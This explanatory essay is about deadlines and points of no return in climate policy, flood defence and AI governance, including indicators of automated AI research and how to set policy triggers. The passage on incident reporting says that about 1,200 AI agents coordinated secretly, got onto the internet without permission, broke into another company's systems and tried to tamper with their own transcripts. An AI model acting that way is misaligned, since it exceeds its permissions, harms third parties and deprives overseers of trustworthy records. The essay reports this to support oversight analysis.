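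The 2035 date looks optimistic now. By the end of 2025, people had emitted roughly 120 of the 424 billion tonnes, leaving about 300. But the Global Carbon Project, an international group that tracks emissions, estimated in late 2025 that only about 290 billion tonnes were left for an even chance of staying below 2 °C. In the last full assessment by the UN's climate panel, the amount for a 67% chance was about 55 billion tonnes smaller than for an even chance, which suggests that about 235 billion are left for a 67% chance. With emissions now at about 11.5 billion tonnes a year, the slower transition in the rough sum would use 244 billion, so it is already slightly too late to start it. The faster transition could start as late as 2037. These newer estimates define the limit a little differently from the 2018 study, so the comparison is approximate.

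Even 2037 would be far too late to start planning, because the calculation leaves out the time needed to prepare. Renewables' share of the world's energy has been rising by well under one percentage point a year, and raising that to five points a year would first require new power lines, factories and permits.

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that talk of tipping points conveys urgency without giving people a meaningful basis for action. Some of this criticism also applies to a climate deadline. Governments chose the 2 °C limit, and a transition that starts a year late still prevents a good deal of warming. The date is useful only when given with its limit, its probability and the assumed speed of transition, but newspapers tend to print the date alone.

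### London's flood defences

Planners in London have used the same subtraction for a real decision. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, protects the city from high tides and storm surges. Its designers in the 1970s expected it to give enough protection until about 2030. Later studies found that the sea was rising more slowly than the designers had allowed for, and that with some changes the barrier could last until about 2070.

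The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, works back from that limit in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan. By 2070 London will need either a much improved barrier or a new one, and the best choice depends on how fast the sea rises. The agency keeps several designs under consideration and sets a date for choosing between them. The original 2012 plan set this date at 2050, leaving twenty years to get permission, raise the money and build. In 2023 the agency moved the date to 2040. It still expected the present barrier to last until 2070, but now allowed thirty years for the work.

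The history of the first barrier supports the longer allowance. A flood in 1953 killed more than 300 people in England and convinced the government that London needed better protection. Construction began only in 1974 and took eight years, so the barrier came into service in 1982, 29 years after the flood.

The 2023 update also brought forward the date for raising the river walls upstream of the barrier, from 2065 to 2050. The barrier becomes less reliable if it has to close more than about fifty times a year, and it reached that number in the winter of 2013–14. Higher walls would let the barrier stay open on more tides.

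The plan works well as a method because the agency can measure the sea level every year, has built a barrier before, and has decades to correct its mistakes. No government has yet had to pay for the replacement, which will be the plan's hardest test.

### Lead times for remedies against AI risk

Nobody has decades of measurements for AI, and the lead times may be longer than the time left. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

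Lead times for new remedies have to come from precedents. The table below uses them to show how likely a remedy started in December 2026 is to come too late, under two guesses about the date of crossing. For the first guess, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, as giving superintelligence about a one-third chance of arriving within a year if development continues as it is. The second is from an invented sceptic who puts the chance at 5%. Both columns assume that the chance stays the same in each later year, and that the arrival of superintelligence is the crossing.

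| Precedent | Time it took | Too late, at one third a year | Too late, at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency law: the American bank rescue of 2008 | 2 weeks | 2% | under 1% |
| State law: California's 2025 act on advanced AI | 12 months | 33% | 5% |
| Arms treaty: the first SALT agreement | 30 months | 64% | 12% |
| Security upgrade: new protections for American federal networks, 2021–24 | 40 months | 74% | 16% |
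| Verification technology: satellites to detect nuclear tests, 1959–63 | about 4 years | 80% | 19% |
| Broad law: the EU's AI Act, from proposal to its rules for general-purpose models | 52 months | 83% | 20% |
| Arms treaty: the partial nuclear test ban, 1958–63 | 57 months | 85% | 22% |

At a rate of one third a year, the chance that the crossing has happened reaches 10% in early March 2027. Someone who accepts no more than a 10% risk should therefore have started a law that takes twelve months in March 2026, and a treaty like SALT in September 2024. The sceptic has until December 2028 to have a remedy in place, but should still have started the treaty in June 2026. So even people who disagree widely about when superintelligence will arrive can agree that the slow remedies are already late.

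The percentages are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. The point of no return could also come before superintelligence, for instance if people lose the will to limit AI, or some time after it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

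Lead times can shrink greatly in a crisis or with preparation. The test ban took nearly five years of talks, but the negotiators in Moscow settled the final text in ten days. The United States had started developing its detection satellites in 1959 and launched the first pair a week after the treaty came into force. If the engineers had waited for the treaty, the satellites would have been four years late.

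Employees of AI companies asked for this kind of preparation in July 2026, in an open letter with 1,224 signatures that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. They wanted to shorten the lead time of a slowdown that governments might choose later, and did not ask for one now. Shortening the lead time is worthwhile even for people who doubt that a slowdown will be necessary.

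Hashim thinks the American states are the best hope for passing a law quickly. In November 2026, a report for California's governor recommended giving the state the power to cap AI systems' work on building their successors and to order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working on the recommendations with the legislature in January. If this takes as long as California's 2025 act did, the law will take effect in early 2028. By Christiano's estimate, there is about a two-in-three chance that this would be soon enough, so Hashim is right that it is too early to give up on legislation.

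Faster progress can also make a remedy late before anyone has started it. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years. If somebody expected the crossing in six years, at the end of 2032, and then learned that progress had doubled in speed, their expected date would move to three years away, at the end of 2029. For a remedy that takes four years, the latest start date would move from the end of 2028 to the end of 2025. As Mother Jones notes, Anthropic withheld most of the important evidence for METR's estimate, so outsiders can't judge how much to move their own dates.

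### A six-week delay that buys two or three days

The other way to gain time is to delay the crossing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

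On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large amount of data. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the start moved from November to January, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment first, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

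The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated how much time this gains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. About 150 delays of this size would add up to one year.

The gain is so small mainly because other research continues. A new model depends on pretraining, but also on better algorithms, later stages of training and thousands of smaller experiments. A delay to pretraining doesn't delay the model if the other work needs that time anyway. Anthropic's smaller experiments continued during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of it, though by no means all.

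The growth of computing power shrinks the gain further. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company uses four times as much computing power each year, and that dangerous capabilities arrive once it has used a certain total. If it stops everything for six weeks a year before that point, it delays those capabilities by only about ten days, because by then it can make up the lost computing four times as fast. If it uses half of the idle machines for other useful research, the delay is about five days. The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed, but this example shows how a six-week pause can gain only a few days.

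ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that a company that permanently gives up a large share of its computers also loses relatively little ground, because each further step in ability takes several times more computing power than the last. With computing power growing fourfold each year, a company that permanently halves its supply falls only six months behind.

A rule that interrupts the cycle in which each model helps build the next does much better. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help develop its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Lifland gives estimates for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all office work.

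| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Each waiting period delays the earlier milestone by roughly its own length and the later one by roughly twice that, as if there were one important handover from model to model before automated research and another after it. The estimate for the longer period generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, however small. Both estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

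Competitors limit how much time any one country can gain by stopping alone. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. On these figures, if American companies stopped completely, a Chinese company might reach the same point six to 14 months later. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

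Anthropic's delay also has value beyond the two or three days. Amodei said that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to work on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. If they finish a necessary safeguard three months sooner, that helps as much as putting off the crossing by three months. Nobody has published an estimate of this effect. Outsiders also can't check the delay itself, because both the original date and the new one come only from Anthropic, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains. The same critic points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October.

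### Deadlines that people have announced

Several prominent people have publicly given dates for a point of no return with AI. Most of these warnings leave out at least two of the five parts of a well-specified claim: a date, a group, the group's actions, an outcome, and how much difference the group could make.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, briefed members of the American Congress in September 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, he told them that they might have a year left, and little longer than that. That gives Congress until about September 2027 to keep AI from getting out of control. Hinton told reporters that "we need to slow down". In an interview on 6 October, summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he was more definite about the action but less so about the date.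 He said companies should have to prove that their most capable models are safe before release, as drug makers do, and that there might be one or two years left to prepare.

It is unclear whether Hinton meant that Congress has a year to pass a law or a year until the law has to be working. If he meant the second and the law took twelve months, like California's, its supporters had to introduce it in the month of the briefing. Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* mentions two bills before Congress, one that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down and another that would ban superintelligence. But bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so their supporters will have to start again with about eight months left. Democrats will then control both houses, and the two reporters in Harvard Gazette's *What do next two years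 look like from Oval Office?* (2026) doubt that President Trump will work with them.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving and that how humanity acted "over the next year" would have great consequences. Common Dreams reported this as a warning about a point of no return. Wang did warn that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and rejected any "handover" of society to AI, but did not say that it would be too late after a year. In Wang's account, humanity, or sometimes the whole AI industry, has to do something "meaningfully different" from the default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang gave no hint of what this might be and did not say that Meta would slow down. Wang's warning is nearly useless as a deadline, because nobody could tell in November 2027 whether people had met it.

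Other warnings estimate when an event might happen. Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, AI agents with the wrong goals might take lasting control of large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The latest start date for preventing either event is the event's date minus the lead time, and for most laws that date has already passed. The event Amodei describes would be recoverable, so it is not an existential catastrophe.

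Mowshowitz comes closest to forecasting a loss date. *Quickly, There's No Time* calls it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass "the full point of no return" during 2027, and recommends plans that work whether the crucial events come that year or later. The forecast includes an outcome, a period and a rough probability, but not who could do what before then.

| Warning | Date | Who should act | Outcome | Action |
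|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | about September 2027, perhaps 2028 | Congress | AI out of control | slow down; require approval before release |
| Wang | none, but the next year matters | humanity, the AI industry | loss of control to AI | not specified |
| Christiano | event possible by May 2027 | not specified | mass deaths or overthrow of the government | pause |
| Amodei | event possible by March to September 2027 | AI companies, governments | very costly cyberattacks | slow down; outside evaluators |
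| Mowshowitz | 2027, but unlikely | not specified | humanity loses control of its future | not specified |

None of the five gives the size of the difference that acting in time would make. Hinton's warning needs the least work to complete. With invented numbers for the missing parts, it might read:

> September 2027 is the last date on which Congress could require companies to get approval before releasing their most capable models and thereby lower the chance of a permanent loss of control over AI by at least five percentage points. That outcome would mean losing more than half of the expected value the future had in September 2026.

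People can argue about the claim in this form, and it has a clear weakness. Hinton is worried about AI that designs better AI, and a company can use unreleased models for this. A law that applies only at release could take effect well before September 2027 and still be too late for a system already running inside the company. Amodei's proposed law would also require risk assessments before training and before a company uses a new model internally, so it addresses Hinton's worry better than Hinton's own remedy does.

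## Watching for the approach and choosing when to act

People who accept a date like Hinton's September 2027 can keep taking measurements and revise the date as they learn more. They have to measure something that changes well before the loss. In some physical systems, measuring ordinary fluctuations may be enough. In most other cases, they have to work out what would cause the loss and measure that.

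### Slower recovery as a warning sign

As some lakes, grasslands and ocean currents approach a tipping point, they may recover more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. The process resembles a marble in a bowl that gradually flattens. After each push, the marble takes longer to roll back to the middle, and at the tipping point it rolls out and does not come back.

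A simple model shows what an observer would see. Let x be the system's distance from its normal state, and let φ (phi) be the share of that distance that carries over from one step to the next. Each step also brings a random shock:

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + shock

If the shocks have variance σ², the variance V of x settles at the value where V = φ²V + σ². Solving for V gives

V = σ²/(1 − φ²)

When φ is 0.5, the variance is 1.33σ². When φ is 0.9, it is 5.26σ², about four times as large. Disturbances also last longer when φ is higher. Half of a shock remains after one step at 0.5, and after six or seven steps at 0.9. An observer can therefore look for growing fluctuations and for successive measurements that become more alike.

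Growing fluctuations alone are poor evidence that a system is approaching a point of no return, because the shocks may have become larger. If the shock variance σ² quadruples, the variance of the fluctuations also quadruples, but the autocorrelation φ stays the same and the system recovers as fast as before.

Estimating φ takes a long record. With n measurements, the standard error is about √((1 − φ²)/n). Suppose we measure once a year, and φ rises from 0.5 in one 50-year period to 0.6 in the next. The standard error of the difference is about 0.17, which is larger than the rise itself, so nobody could tell the rise from chance. For the rise to be twice its standard error, each period would have to last about 550 years.

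### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north to the seas around Greenland, where the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Melting ice and extra rain make the surface water fresher and lighter, so less of it sinks. If the circulation collapsed, north-western Europe would become much colder and the tropical rains would shift.

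In 2023, the climate physicist Peter Ditlevsen and the statistician Susanne Ditlevsen forecast in *Nature Communications* that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in, after subtracting the effect of global warming. The fluctuations in this temperature record had become larger and more persistent. The Ditlevsens assumed that the circulation had been moving steadily towards a tipping point since the 1920s, and extrapolated to the year when it would lose stability.

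A year later, Maya Ben-Yami and three colleagues argued in *Science Advances* that historical data can't support such a date. When they repeated the calculation with other temperature records and other stand-ins for the circulation, they got dates from 2050 to 8065. They also doubted that the approach to a tipping point would be steady, or that the temperature of one patch of sea represents the whole circulation. Few ships took measurements there in the nineteenth century, and researchers have since filled the gaps with calculated values. Both the gaps and the calculated values can change the record's variance even if the sea stays the same.

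The circulation may not have a single threshold. Kopp and colleagues cite a review that put the threshold between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of warming, with low confidence. They add that in some climate models the circulation sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under the same emissions.

The criticism of the date is convincing, since nobody can plan around a range of six thousand years. But it does not show that the circulation is stable, and a loss of stability is a reason to cut emissions even if nobody can date it. Even a correct date would only mark the collapse itself, and the last chance to prevent it would come much earlier.

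### Losses that give no such warning

A large enough shock can knock a marble out of a bowl that has not flattened. Peter Ditlevsen made this point in 2010, when he and Sigfus Johnsen looked for critical slowing down before the abrupt warmings in Greenland during the last ice age and found none. They concluded that random shocks had probably caused the warmings, and that nobody could have predicted them from earlier fluctuations.

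A system can also change too fast for the statistics to give a warning. If φ climbs from 0.5 to 1 in twenty steps, the system tips before anyone has enough measurements to detect the rise. And many losses start with a decision or a single accident. Earlier fluctuations gave no sign that the American government would choose to go on testing MIRVs, and they would give no sign of a coup or the release of a mirror bacterium.

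Most of the ways people might lose control of AI are of this kind. Anyone who wants to see them coming has to know how they would happen and measure the steps leading to them, as opponents of MIRVs did by counting flight tests.

### Measuring how far AI has automated AI research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), from autumn 2026, was an unusually direct attempt to say what to measure. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Greaves. They define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less.

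Thousands of people now do research at the leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems became as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, one company's computers could do the work of at least millions of researchers. Those systems would then build better ones, which would do still more research.

Whether this feedback speeds up or fades depends on r, the returns to research effort. New ideas get harder to find as a field matures, but each improvement in AI adds to the research workforce. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty, and slows if r is below 1. Estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

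Chan and colleagues average the parameters behind those estimates and calculate that, after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

The same formula shows why governments may run out of time to act. The pace doubles after about nine and a half months, and reaches ten times the original only seven and a half months later. If legislators see that the pace has doubled and then start work on a law that needs twelve months to take effect, it will come into force more than four months after the pace has reached ten times the original. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments have to prepare beforehand and act on those preparations as evidence comes in.

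People may also lose the means to act. Staff who no longer do the research have fewer chances to find problems and less of the expertise to fix them. A company or country could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, after which nobody else could stop it. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that automation may speed up AI's capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond.

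The seventeen-month estimate is much less certain than the mechanism. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for r includes values below 1. Limited growth in computing power for experiments, a limited supply of data, tasks that AI can't do, and training runs of three months or more could all slow progress. The calculation also starts from full automation, which no company has reached, so it does not show how much time is left today.

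Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report several things to them and to outside auditors:

| What companies would report | What it would help to judge |
|---|---|
| The share of research contributions that AI produces | How far automation has gone |
| How fast algorithms are becoming more efficient | Whether progress is accelerating |
| How spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers | The value of r, and what might slow progress |
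| Who decides to give AI systems more research work, and how people oversee it | Whether people are keeping control |
| Incidents with AI systems inside the company | Whether safeguards are failing |

Incidents belong on the list partly because AI systems can interfere with the records that people rely on. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on security tests. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

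Some companies already publish part of this. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of research work its AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate on tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The October rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them. These figures don't show which company is further along, because Anthropic's is a share of all research work and OpenAI's are success rates on selected tasks. OpenAI wants governments to require such reports from AI developers.

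Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were split on whether governments should set red lines, limits that would set off a strong response if a company crossed them, but almost all favoured more transparency. There is also no agreed number at which an intelligence explosion begins. Chan and colleagues admit that defining one precisely is tricky and leave it to later work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

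### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest outsiders have come to reading these indicators. METR's staff had access to the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including results from unreleased models. They estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this figure could be considerably off. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

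The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many tests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on that index since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up, and it attributes about 80% of it to AI, though with great uncertainty.

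The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. On the other hand, the speed-up could grow as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw nothing likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

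Staff polls turned out to be a poor substitute for measurement. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave this little weight because people had answered without much thought and because one person's output is different from the whole company's pace. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey and for overlooking that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automates it.

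Outsiders who could see only the public models would have noticed the acceleration much later. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone are consistent with one jump and an otherwise steady pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Informed people had also expected less acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

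Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's removal of most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the evidence was commercially sensitive and would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a problem with indicators taken from the mechanism, because the details that would best convince the public may also help competitors speed up. A developer can avoid most of this problem by showing the details in confidence to a government or an auditor.

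Anthropic's own threshold shows that people can disagree about a reading even when they have the data. In August, the company wrote in the public version of a document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

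Anthropic then said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated progress. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* notes that the company also admitted it had not always recognised past accelerations immediately and might miss future ones. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a further amendment to its S-1, the securities filing for the listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

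It makes sense to base a warning on expected progress, because a company that waits until it observes the speed-up loses the time it needs to respond. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement, so a company reluctant to act could keep its forecast just below the threshold indefinitely, and nobody outside could prove it wrong. It would be safer to have an outside evaluator make the forecast, and to count a measured speed-up as crossing the threshold regardless of the forecast.

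### Setting a trigger

A threshold is useful only if somebody has to respond when it is crossed. A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that sets off an agreed action. The right level for a trigger depends on how much harm would come from acting too early and how much from acting too late.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means acting when there is no danger. Let M be the cost of a miss, which means failing to act when there is. If the probability of danger is p, acting is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, or

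p > F/(F + M)

If missing a real danger does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 5, people should act once the probability of danger passes about 5%. If a false alarm does 50 units of harm, they should wait until the probability passes 33%.

An indicator has to be translated into such a probability. Suppose the chance of danger is 10% to begin with. The indicator passes a low level in 90% of dangerous cases and 30% of harmless ones. It passes a high level in 50% of dangerous cases and 2% of harmless ones. The probability of danger rises to 25% when the indicator passes the low level and 74% when it passes the high one. The table gives the average loss from mistakes under four rules.

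| People act | If a false alarm costs 5 | If a false alarm costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| always | 4.5 | 45 |
| at the low level | 2.4 | 14.5 |
| at the high level | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| never | 10 | 10 |

Less disruptive actions should start at a lower threshold than more disruptive ones, so a good plan has several triggers. For AI, the less disruptive actions might include drafting an emergency law, developing ways to verify a treaty and placing auditors inside companies. Stopping all large training runs would be a more disruptive action.

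For an existential catastrophe, M is so large that the rule seems to favor acting on almost any signal. That is right for precautions with little downside, which people should take without waiting for a trigger, but not for actions that could themselves do permanent harm, such as creating a world government with no way to dissolve it, because F is then enormous too.

The trigger level also has to allow for lead time. Chan and colleagues calculate that work on a law that takes twelve months to prepare has to start about five months after full automation if the law is to be ready before progress is ten times as fast. By then, the pace would have risen by only about 40%. METR's range for Anthropic ran from 1.3 to 3, so even an evaluator with inside access might not know whether the trigger had been reached. Better measurement would help, but it would be easier to choose an earlier trigger, such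 as the share of research that AI does without close supervision.

Frequent checks produce false alarms even when each check is fairly reliable. If a monthly reading has a 2% chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is 91%. Requiring two positive readings in a row would prevent most false alarms but delay real ones by a month.

People may also withdraw a trigger before it goes off. Anthropic's safety policy used to say that if its AI reached a certain threshold, the company would stop training unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to commit to this alone while competitors raced ahead. In the formula, F is high for a company that stops alone, because it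 loses its place in the market if the alarm is false. If all its competitors have to stop at the same reading, F is much lower for each company, so a shared trigger can be set lower and is less likely to be withdrawn.

### The value of waiting to learn

People who have seen a warning still have to choose between acting now and finding out more. Suppose a step that nobody can undo gains 10 with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise loses 20. Taking it now is worth

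0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Suppose that by waiting a year, at a cost of 1, people can learn for certain how the step would turn out. They then take it only if it would go well, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

Waiting is better by 3 because it avoids the one case in five that ends badly, even though the step looks good on present evidence.

The opportunity may disappear during the wait. If the probability of this is q, waiting is worth 8(1 − q) − 1. This falls to 4 when q is 37.5%, so waiting is the worse choice if q is any higher. Less reliable research lowers this limit. If the year's research gives the right answer only nine times in ten, waiting is worth 5.8 when q is zero and becomes the worse choice once q passes about 26%.

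The advantage of waiting also depends on the step being hard to undo. If people could reverse a bad result and lose only 2 instead of 20, acting at once and learning from the result would be worth 7.6, more than the 7 from waiting.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published this argument in 1974, using the example of whether to develop a natural area. If people leave land wild this year, they can still develop it next year, but they can't restore a canyon after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher showed that people who expect to learn more about the value of what they would destroy should be more reluctant to develop, even if they aren't averse to risk. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

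Whether this argument favors delay depends on which choice is irreversible. In Arrow and Fisher's example, doing nothing keeps both options open, but when a point of no return is approaching, doing nothing can close off options. Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. A government that builds the wrong power stations can't recover the money, so it has a reason to wait for better information. It also has a reason to hurry, because much of the carbon dioxide from existing stations will stay in the air for centuries. Whether to wait depends on the size of each loss and on how soon anyone will know more.

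For AI, the argument supports waiting before building a system that nobody could switch off, and moving quickly to pass a temporary law that a legislature could repeal. It gives less support to a permanent ban or a powerful new world body, because those might be hard to undo. Their supporters need better evidence or an expiry clause.

The decision-maker may bear only part of the loss. Suppose the irreversible step is the release of a powerful AI system, and the company releasing it would receive all the gain but suffer only a quarter of the loss, 5 out of 20. Releasing it now and waiting are then each worth 7 to the company. If the company's share of the loss were smaller, or if it had any fear that a rival would release a system first, it would do better to release now, even though waiting would be better for everyone combined.

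Waiting is also useless if the evidence will arrive only after the loss, or never. A government that puts off a decision to learn more should be able to say what it expects to learn, from which measurements, and by when.

### Whether deadlines do more harm than good

Some critics think people should stop talking about deadlines and tipping points, even carefully calculated ones. Kopp and colleagues make the most thorough case for this, focusing on the climate. They complain that researchers have applied "tipping point" to the Atlantic circulation, the Amazon, social cohesion, the price of clean energy and food waste, which have little in common. Even the climate examples differ. Losing an ice sheet is irreversible but takes centuries, while the shrinking of summer sea ice in the Arctic, the first tipping point climate scientists proposed, seems to be neither irreversible nor self-reinforcing.

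People also disagree about which changes to avoid. At the UN climate conference in December 2023, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels might reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences. Many of the negotiators would have welcomed an irreversible shift away from fossil fuels.

Such language is supposed to make people act, but there is little evidence that it does. Kopp and colleagues cite a survey in which the British public had heard less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubts that society could respond to them effectively. In an experiment, people who read about tipping points did not differ significantly from people who read about gradual climate change in how controllable they thought climate change was. Governments more often change policy after a visible crisis for which somebody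 has a remedy ready, and a threshold that nobody can see being crossed produces no such crisis.

Fatalism is a particular danger with points of no return. A person who hears that it will be too late after 2030 may well give up in 2031, although every further tonne of carbon still does some harm. A 2006 editorial in *Nature* raised this worry about climate tipping points.

Missed dates can also damage forecasters' credibility. In 1989, Noel Brown of the UN Environment Programme warned that rising seas could wipe whole nations off the map if governments had not reversed global warming by 2000. Critics still cite this as a failed prediction, although 2000 was Brown's date for the last chance to act and the floods were to come later. The survival of those nations in 2000 therefore did not show whether he was right. The warning was still flawed, because nobody could check it at its own deadline.

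Weather warnings give some idea of the harm false alarms can do. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But tornado warnings are frequent and local, and nobody knows whether people respond the same way to a few warnings, spread over decades, about a threat to the whole world.

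Vagueness is the easiest of these faults to correct. A well-specified claim, like the completed version of Hinton's warning, is much less likely to cause confusion. It also helps against fatalism, because it covers only one outcome and one group. When the deadline for one remedy has passed, a forecaster can say which others are still available and how much they would achieve.

Experimental evidence suggests that a precise limit can help people cooperate. In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten people contribute money to prevent a shared loss. Most groups raised enough when everyone knew exactly how much was needed, but almost every group fell short when people knew only that the amount lay somewhere in a wide range. The result supports announcing a deadline where the boundary is well known, such as a launch window. It is also a reason for caution about announcing one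 for AI, where the range is very wide and a single date would not narrow it.

Governments can get some of the benefit of a precise limit by setting a deadline, without having to claim that any later date would be too late. Industrial countries agreed to stop making CFCs by 1996, although nothing special would have happened to the ozone layer that year. The date gave companies something to plan for and let everyone see whether they had met it.

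Avoiding dates would not make a treaty any faster to negotiate, but forecasters can protect their credibility by saying beforehand what they expect people to observe, and when. The world may look much the same in October 2027 as it did in September, even if Hinton was right that the last chance to act had just passed. If Hinton also said what share of AI research would be automated by then, and how fast progress would be, people would have some way to judge the warning while they could still act on it.
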